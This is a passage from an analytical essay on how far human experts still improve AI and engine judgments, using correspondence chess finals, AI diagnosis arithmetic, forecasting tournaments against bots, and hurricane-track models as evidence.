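| 1st | 1950–1953 | 26% |
| 15th | 1996–2002 | 36% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 54% |
| 20th | 2004–2011 | 68% |
| 24th | 2009–2012 | 74% |
| 27th | 2011–2014 | 88% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 88% |

The small fall at the end is misleading. Edwards (2023), *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, shows that 17 of the 136 games in the 32nd final were decisive, and one player lost 13 of them. The Spectator Australia's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reports that this player seems to have forfeited nearly all his games, since they stopped abruptly in satisfactory positions. Jon Edwards won the final with two wins and 14 draws, finishing ahead of three others on a tiebreak. One of his wins was against the player who lost 13 games, and the other came when an opponent apparently entered the wrong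 move by mistake.

That leaves three games in which one player may have outplayed another, and only one of them was an ordinary win, according to The Spectator Australia. In *Jon Edwards wins the 32nd World Correspondence Championship*, Silver (2022) wrote that technical issues decided the championship more than pure skill did.

In the 33rd final, every game that the players finished was a draw. The federation's own account, Tani (2025), *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, records 126 draws and ten wins. All ten wins followed the sudden death of Aleksandr Dronov, a former champion, during the tournament. Ten players shared the title. In *ELO rating*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess, one player also counted 126 draws but left out the ten wins.

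The 34th final began in December 2024. By August 2026, 54% of its games had finished, all as draws, according to Tani's 2026 report. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) puts the share of draws at around 98% in many correspondence tournaments, so the trend isn't limited to finals.

### What Edwards thinks he added

Edwards ran two servers that could together evaluate nearly 100 million positions a second, but he insists that he didn't win the title simply by having the best computers. He says the best correspondence players don't let their engines choose the moves.

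His clearest example is a 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, the reigning Russian correspondence champion. Edwards played a bishop move that engines had rejected because Black could apparently trap a white knight a few moves later. The engines stopped searching that line just before a second bishop move, a sacrifice that wins for White. When Edwards gave them the position after the sacrifice, a very deep search confirmed that White was winning. He had an unusual reason to look there, because he had written a book about that type of sacrifice.

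This is good evidence that a person could improve on the engines of 2017. It is less clear how much Edwards's judgment contributed to the win, since he also says he beat Lobanov partly because Russian players lacked powerful computers. But better hardware can't fully explain success in correspondence chess, because Morrow reached the American top ten with a computer he had owned since 2008.

Edwards is much less confident that people can improve on current engines. In a second article, *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), he places the Lobanov game in the time before engines began using neural networks to evaluate positions. He thinks people's main remaining hope may be slow manoeuvring in positions with locked pawns, which can require plans dozens of moves long.

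Edwards tried this in the final against Sergey Osipov. He wanted to force one of Black's pawns forward in stages until it reached a square where it could no longer help the defence, and then attack on the other side of the board. His engines couldn't help him choose the moves, because even after five days or more of analysis they rated over a dozen moves the same. It took him 37 moves to force the pawn forward one square to b5. The next stage would have needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which under the rules makes the game a draw. He switched to another plan, but the game was drawn after 119 moves.

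Edwards takes the equal ratings as a sign that engines can't form long plans. But engines may have rated a dozen moves the same because they were equally good, in a position that neither side could win. His plan failed, which fits that explanation better. If it had worked, it would have been strong evidence of a remaining human skill. According to The Spectator Australia, he spent thousands of hours trying to win one game.

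### Why the draws can't settle it

If some players still added more to their engines' play than others did, they should win occasionally. They no longer do in the finals, so the draws are good evidence that people have stopped gaining an edge over *each other*.

They are much weaker evidence about whether a team is better than an engine alone. Chess is almost certainly a draw with good play by both sides, and a player can usually make a slightly inferior move without losing. A team that found better moves than its engine would therefore still draw if its opponents made no serious mistakes, and the engine alone might draw all the same games.

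Suppose an engine playing alone would lose one game in 200 against finalists, and a team would lose one in 400. The engine would get through a 16-game final without a loss 92% of the time, and the team 96% of the time. Even if an engine entered every final for decades, there would probably be too few games to detect the difference.

No engine entered these finals alone, so we can't compare the teams' results with an engine's. A participant in the Lichess discussion suggested joining the federation's events and playing whatever Stockfish recommended after three minutes. He predicted that every game would be a draw, but didn't know anyone who would make the effort. Edwards calls it a fantasy that a laptop running Stockfish can hold correspondence players to a draw, and challenges anyone who believes it to prove it. The blogger Tartajubow mentions in *Random Posts* (2025) that he drew two games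 against an international master while testing an engine, but two games against one opponent are weak evidence.

Decisive games are also weaker evidence for the human contribution than they seem, because the loser had an engine too. One participant in the Lichess discussion, who thinks human guidance is still essential, points out that players continue to win games in the qualifying stages, even with five days for each move. He argues that engines are weakest in the opening, when there are the most possible positions to consider. He gave an example from a qualifier, but another participant replied that even a weak version of Stockfish rejects the losing move almost at once, so the loser had evidently overruled the engine and been wrong.

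In the 32nd and 33rd finals, as many as 24 of the 27 decisive games resulted from a forfeit, a death or a mistake in entering a move. An engine playing by itself would have avoided these losses, except any caused by equipment failure. On this evidence, involving a person loses some games, and any benefit is too small to see. There could still be a benefit, because a game in which a person rescued a lost position would look like any other draw in the results.

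Nickel describes a tournament, begun in November 2025, that is testing a scoring system devised by Venceslav Rutar, a retired physicist. A win earns five points. In a draw, the player with more material left on the board gets three points and the other gets one, or each gets two if they are level. This should make the results more informative by separating more of the players. But extra material is not always an advantage, so the system rewards something slightly different from good chess, and it would still only compare teams with other teams.

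Engine tournaments have a better solution. According to the Lichess discussion, the organizers of the Top Chess Engine Championship start games from positions where one side is already ahead by about a pawn, which makes a win and a draw roughly equally likely. Each pair of engines plays every position twice, once from each side. An engine that wins with the advantage and draws against it has shown it is stronger. The size of the advantage has to be precise, because at only 0.8 pawns almost every game would be drawn.

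Teams could play engines in the same way. Both sides would need the same engine, hardware and thinking time, and researchers would need to count the team's good and bad overrides. Researchers should also try a second engine in the human's role. Such a match would leave out the choice of opening, where Morrow thinks people matter most, but it could show whether people improve an engine's play in the rest of the game.

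### How far the comparison with diagnosis holds

Edwards calls correspondence chess a "canary in the coal mine" and expects medicine, law and accounting to come under stress within a decade. The comparison is useful, but chess differs from diagnosis in ways that made it unusually easy for machines to catch up.

The person and the engine see the same board, and everything that matters about the position is on it, so the player has no extra information like Meehl's broken leg. The closest thing is knowledge of the opponent. Edwards chose his opening against Osipov partly because Osipov had once handled it inaccurately, but he learned this from old games that a program could also search. A doctor, by contrast, may learn something in the examination room that isn't recorded anywhere.

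A chess game also has an undisputed result, whereas a diagnosis can often be checked only against a panel's opinion. Players can even look up the correct outcome of any position with seven pieces or fewer in a database called a tablebase.

Because chess games have exact results, engines could learn by playing against themselves, which took little more than computing power. In 2018, Morrow doubted that Leela, an engine trained this way, could catch up with the knowledge correspondence players had built up. In 2023, Edwards named Leela as one of the engines that had made winning so difficult. A diagnostic AI can practise on simulated patients, but it can't rerun a real patient's case to see how the disease would have developed.

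So chess is a better guide to what happens when a radiologist and an AI read the same image, or a doctor and a model read the same written case, than when a doctor examines a patient. A chess player can make some mistakes in a drawn position and still draw, but even in a written case, a wrong diagnosis counts against whoever made it, however good the rest of their reasoning was. Studies of diagnosis can therefore still measure differences that no longer show up in the results of chess finals.

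Chess players can, though, test their doubts about an engine more easily than doctors can test theirs about an AI's diagnosis. When Edwards suspected that the engines were wrong about his bishop move, he could play the line forward, have them analyse the resulting position, and drop the idea if it failed, all before making the move. He could therefore override the engines without relying on a hunch. A doctor who suspects that an AI's diagnosis is wrong can order another test or wait to see how the illness develops, but both take time, and the patient may get worse in the meantime.

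## How fast the human contribution shrinks as models improve

The doctor in the break-even example repaired half of an AI's errors and spoiled 5% of its correct answers. If those rates stay fixed while the AI improves, the doctor's effect on 10,000 patients changes as follows:

| AI's error rate | Errors repaired | Correct answers spoiled | Net effect | Highest spoiling rate that does no harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
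| 20% | 1,000 | 400 | +600 | 12.5% |
| 10% | 500 | 450 | +50 | 5.6% |
| 5% | 250 | 475 | −225 | 2.6% |
| 1% | 50 | 495 | −445 | 0.5% |

The benefit of adding a doctor shrinks much faster than the AI's error rate. When the error rate falls from 20% to 10%, the benefit drops from 6 percentage points to half a point, and at 5% it becomes a loss of about 2 points.

How many months this takes depends on how quickly the AI's errors fall. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an estimate by METR, a group that tests AI systems, that the length of task AI can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every seven months since 2019. Length is measured by how long a person would need, and most of the tasks involve software. Ord (2025) fits METR's data with a model in which the AI has the same chance of failing in every minute of work. Under that model, each doubling roughly halves the error rate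 on a task of fixed length. An AI with a 20% error rate would fall to about 5% after 14 months, and the doctor would go from adding 6 points to subtracting 2. This is only an illustration, because diagnostic errors may fall at a different rate from software errors, and the doctor may change too.

### Overriding less, and losing the skill to override

The doctor could slow the decline by overriding the AI less often. If the doctor's spoiling rate halved each time the AI's error rate did, the doctor would never make the results worse. The benefit would still shrink, from 6 points to about 2.8 and then 1.3, because the AI would leave fewer errors to repair.

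People defer more to a stronger AI, but perhaps not enough. In Groh and colleagues' skin-disease experiment, doctors followed the stronger AI more readily but still fell further behind it. Doctors in a clinic would get less feedback to learn from than those in the experiment.

Making the AI's errors easier to spot would help little if doctors kept changing its correct answers. Suppose the AI is wrong on 5% of cases and the doctor corrects every error. That raises accuracy by 5 percentage points, but wrongly changing 5% of the correct answers lowers it by 4.75. A warning that the AI is unsure would therefore be most useful if it also persuaded the doctor to leave the other answers alone.

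The human contribution would shrink faster if the model's remaining errors were ones that people also make. If the doctor could correct only a quarter of those errors, the break-even error rate would rise from 9% to 17%. People and models may already share errors on some tasks. Xu and colleagues found that people did no better than GPT-5-mini on the questions where it was least confident.

Relying on AI might also make doctors worse at repairing its errors. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a study of experienced endoscopists by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the endoscopists found adenomas in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it, down from 28.4% before. If a doctor's ability to repair the AI's errors fell by the same proportion, about a fifth, the half-point benefit at a 10% error rate would become a half-point loss.

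Critics have given good reasons to doubt that the endoscopists lost skill. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The study included only 19 endoscopists and didn't report how long they spent withdrawing the scope, which is when they examine the bowel. The number of adenomas found per colonoscopy also didn't fall significantly, though one would expect it to if the doctors had become less skilled.

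Evidence from other fields is mixed on whether people lose skills when they rely on machines. Pilots who rely on automation mostly keep their manual skills but get worse at diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next, which are the skills a final human judge needs. But reviews of classroom studies found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. Skill loss could plausibly make the human contribution shrink faster, but nobody can yet reliably estimate the effect.

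### Professional forecasters against bots

In six tournaments since 2024, the forecasting platform Metaculus has matched a team of ten professional forecasters against the ten best bots, which are automated systems built on language models. Both teams estimate the probabilities of events such as a company filing to go public by a certain date, and Metaculus uses a formula to combine each team's answers.

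The score depends on the logarithm of the probability that each team gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point lead is like giving the true outcome a 61% chance when the other team gives it 50%. The scores below come from Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), and the confidence intervals come from Metaculus's earlier reports.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals | 95% confidence interval |
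|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Not significant (p = 0.935) |

The professionals' lead over the bots fell from 20 points to almost nothing in about a year, but not steadily. In mid-2025, the results of the first four seasons gave no reason to think the bots were catching up. Each season used new questions and different bots, so the exact changes are uncertain.

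The spring 2026 interval is less than half as wide as the one for Q2 2025, though the number of questions was about the same. This implies that the gap between the bots' and the professionals' scores on a typical question more than halved. The two teams may therefore have begun to give more similar forecasts, leaving each with less to correct in the other's. A different mix of questions could also explain part of the change.

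The best individuals held on longer. According to Metaculus, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring 2026. By summer, four did.

People also contribute by building the bots. In spring 2026, none of the bots that Metaculus ran with its own standard prompt reached the top ten, so outside builders had evidently improved on that prompt. *Programming Prescience* (2026), a study of such builders, found that they checked forecasts closely during development. Once a bot was running, they checked it when something seemed odd and reviewed its work systematically after it had made many predictions. They used their judgment without approving every forecast.

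*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026, similarly reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accuracy. Its human benchmark is weaker than the previous comparison's, because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

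Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and made few updates, whereas they normally discuss and revise their forecasts. Good Judgment also suspects that some systems mainly copy prediction-market prices. In an earlier test, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Both objections are fair, even though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions. Its other argument, that Metaculus's professionals had always won by a large margin, does not fit the results of the two 2026 seasons.

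The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says they are now close. He has since worked with a company that makes forecasting AI.

### People forecasting with a model

A weaker forecaster can still improve on a stronger one's forecasts by making different mistakes. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that was less accurate than prediction markets, but combining its forecasts with the market's gave better results than the market alone. People who fall slightly behind AI might be useful in the same way.

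People are less likely to improve on a model's judgments when they are much less accurate than the model. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, the task was to predict which of two technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise more money. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on about 79% of pairs and the best human forecaster on about 60%. Adding human judgments to Gemini's did not improve the predictions.

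Both of these studies combined forecasts by a formula. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) instead tested people who used a model and then entered their own forecasts. Students and other adults in Berkeley, California, worked in groups of three on live questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money. Some groups had one of four language models and the rest had no AI. The table gives the groups' Brier scores, which measure the squared error of the probabilities. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 25.

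| Forecaster | People | Brier score (×100) |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket's prices | – | 3.5 |
| Language models alone, average of four | – | 5.5 |
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the model to check their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 3.8 |

The 42 people with AI averaged about 13.6 overall, slightly better than people without it and far worse than the models alone. But the last group beat all four models, the best of which scored 4.6. Ming found that the group's members were more curious, more willing to doubt themselves and better at seeing other points of view.

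This group is an exception, but the evidence for it is thin. Ming sorted people by working style after the fact. Participants worked in threes, so the nine may have come from only a few teams and shared the same good ideas. Their lead over the average model was not statistically significant (p = 0.06).

Some of the other scores are odd too. People who adopted the model's answers should have scored about as well as the model, but their error was nearly twice as large. Those who used it to check their own guesses would have done better by answering 50% to everything. Ming calls the study a pilot and plans a larger one that would assign people to a working style where possible.

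### Hurricane forecasters who see the models

The US National Hurricane Center provides a better test of humans making the final judgment. Its forecasters see the computer models' predictions before issuing an official forecast, and the storm's actual path is known a few days later. Comparing the official forecast's error with a model's shows whether the forecasters improved on that model.

Hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reports in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that Google DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths more accurately than the official forecasts in the season up to 6 September, by as much as 30% at five days. It had also beaten them at most lead times in 2025, its first season. The model and the official forecasts were about equally accurate on storm strength, and a formula that combines several models and corrects their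 biases did best.

The forecasters deliberately give up some accuracy by adjusting the official path gradually. A model's predicted path can jump back and forth every six or twelve hours, which is a serious problem for anyone deciding whether to evacuate a city. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had a smaller average error than the official forecast, but its predicted path jumped around more. James Franklin, the former Hurricane Center official who compiled the figures, thought the official forecast had settled on the right path sooner.

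So part of the 30% gap came from forecasters giving up accuracy for consistency rather than from poor judgment, but we can't tell how much. Consistency may not require a person either, since a formula could smooth the model's forecasts.

The season was also unusual, so the results may not be typical of Atlantic storms. *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (Commander, 2026) reports only one Atlantic hurricane, compared with ten in the eastern Pacific. That hurricane, Isaias, came in October, after the period the figures cover. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes it as another big success for DeepMind's model.

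Google DeepMind (2026) says its model forecasts the weather three days ahead as accurately as earlier models did two days ahead, a gain it compares to about a decade of ordinary progress. Forecasters who learned when to distrust the older models may need time to learn when, if ever, to distrust this one.

### The pooled experiments point the other way

If better AI always reduced what people add, teams in newer experiments should do worse relative to their better member. In the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, they did better:

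| Year published | Comparisons | Team against the better of the two | Team against the person | Team against the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 68 | −0.56 | +0.64 | −0.21 |
| 2021 | 107 | −0.47 | +0.60 | −0.11 |
| 2022 | 130 | +0.01 | +0.58 | +0.82 |
| 2023 (to June) | 65 | +0.11 | +0.81 | +0.67 |

The differences between years are statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may have got better at designing experiments where people and AI complement each other, but they stress that any progress was slow.

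The last two columns suggest that the trend may instead reflect changes in the tasks and systems studied. In 2020, teams on average did better than the person alone but slightly worse than the AI alone, so the AI must usually have been the stronger of the two. By 2022 and 2023, the person and the AI were much closer. AI was improving in those years, so the gap probably narrowed because researchers chose harder tasks or weaker systems. The trend therefore doesn't show what happens when AI improves at the same task. It also hasn't clearly continued, since the later analysis of generative AI found a shortfall of 0.35.

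### Longer and more open-ended work

People have kept more of an advantage on work that takes a long time and has no single right answer. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in November 2026, found that AI alone still fell short of professional standards on such work. When an AI often falls short, a person has many errors to repair and can improve the overall result despite sometimes overriding the AI when it was right. But a test of AI alone can't show how many errors a person would repair.

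The time allowed can matter as much as the type of work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an earlier comparison of AI agents and human experts on AI research tasks. When both had two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts, but with 32 hours the experts scored twice as high as the agents. Those agents are now out of date, but the result shows why giving a single date for AI overtaking people can mislead, even within one field.

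The human lead on open-ended work has been shrinking too. OpenAI's GDPval test uses 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as producing a report, and experienced professionals grade the results without knowing whether a human or a model produced them. In 2025, they rated the best model's work at least as good as the human expert's on just under half of the tasks, roughly three times the share a year earlier. The human lead shrank even faster on graduate-level science questions, which have definite answers. In late 2023, experts scored 65% and the best model scored 39%, but models passed the experts within about a year.

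### Why there is no general rate

How long people remain useful after AI overtakes them varies widely. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, but in 2017 the correspondence player Edwards still found a winning move that his engines had rejected. In hurricane tracking, DeepMind's model was more accurate in its first season than forecasters who had the models' help. One possible reason is that a correspondence player can spend days testing a doubt about an engine's move, while a hurricane forecaster has to issue a new forecast every few hours.

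Most of the other evidence doesn't measure the human contribution. The Metaculus scores compare people with bots, and GDPval compares people's work with a model's. The physician trials come closer, but when researchers tested the newer model on the same cases, no doctors worked with it.

To measure how fast the human contribution shrinks, researchers would have to give similar groups of experts increasingly accurate models, with new cases of equal difficulty for each model. They would then count how many of each model's wrong answers the experts corrected and how many of its right answers they spoiled. Each group would also need time to get used to its model, or the results would mix the effect of a better model with the effect of an unfamiliar one. New models arrive every few months, so the experts might barely learn one model's weaknesses before the next replaces it.
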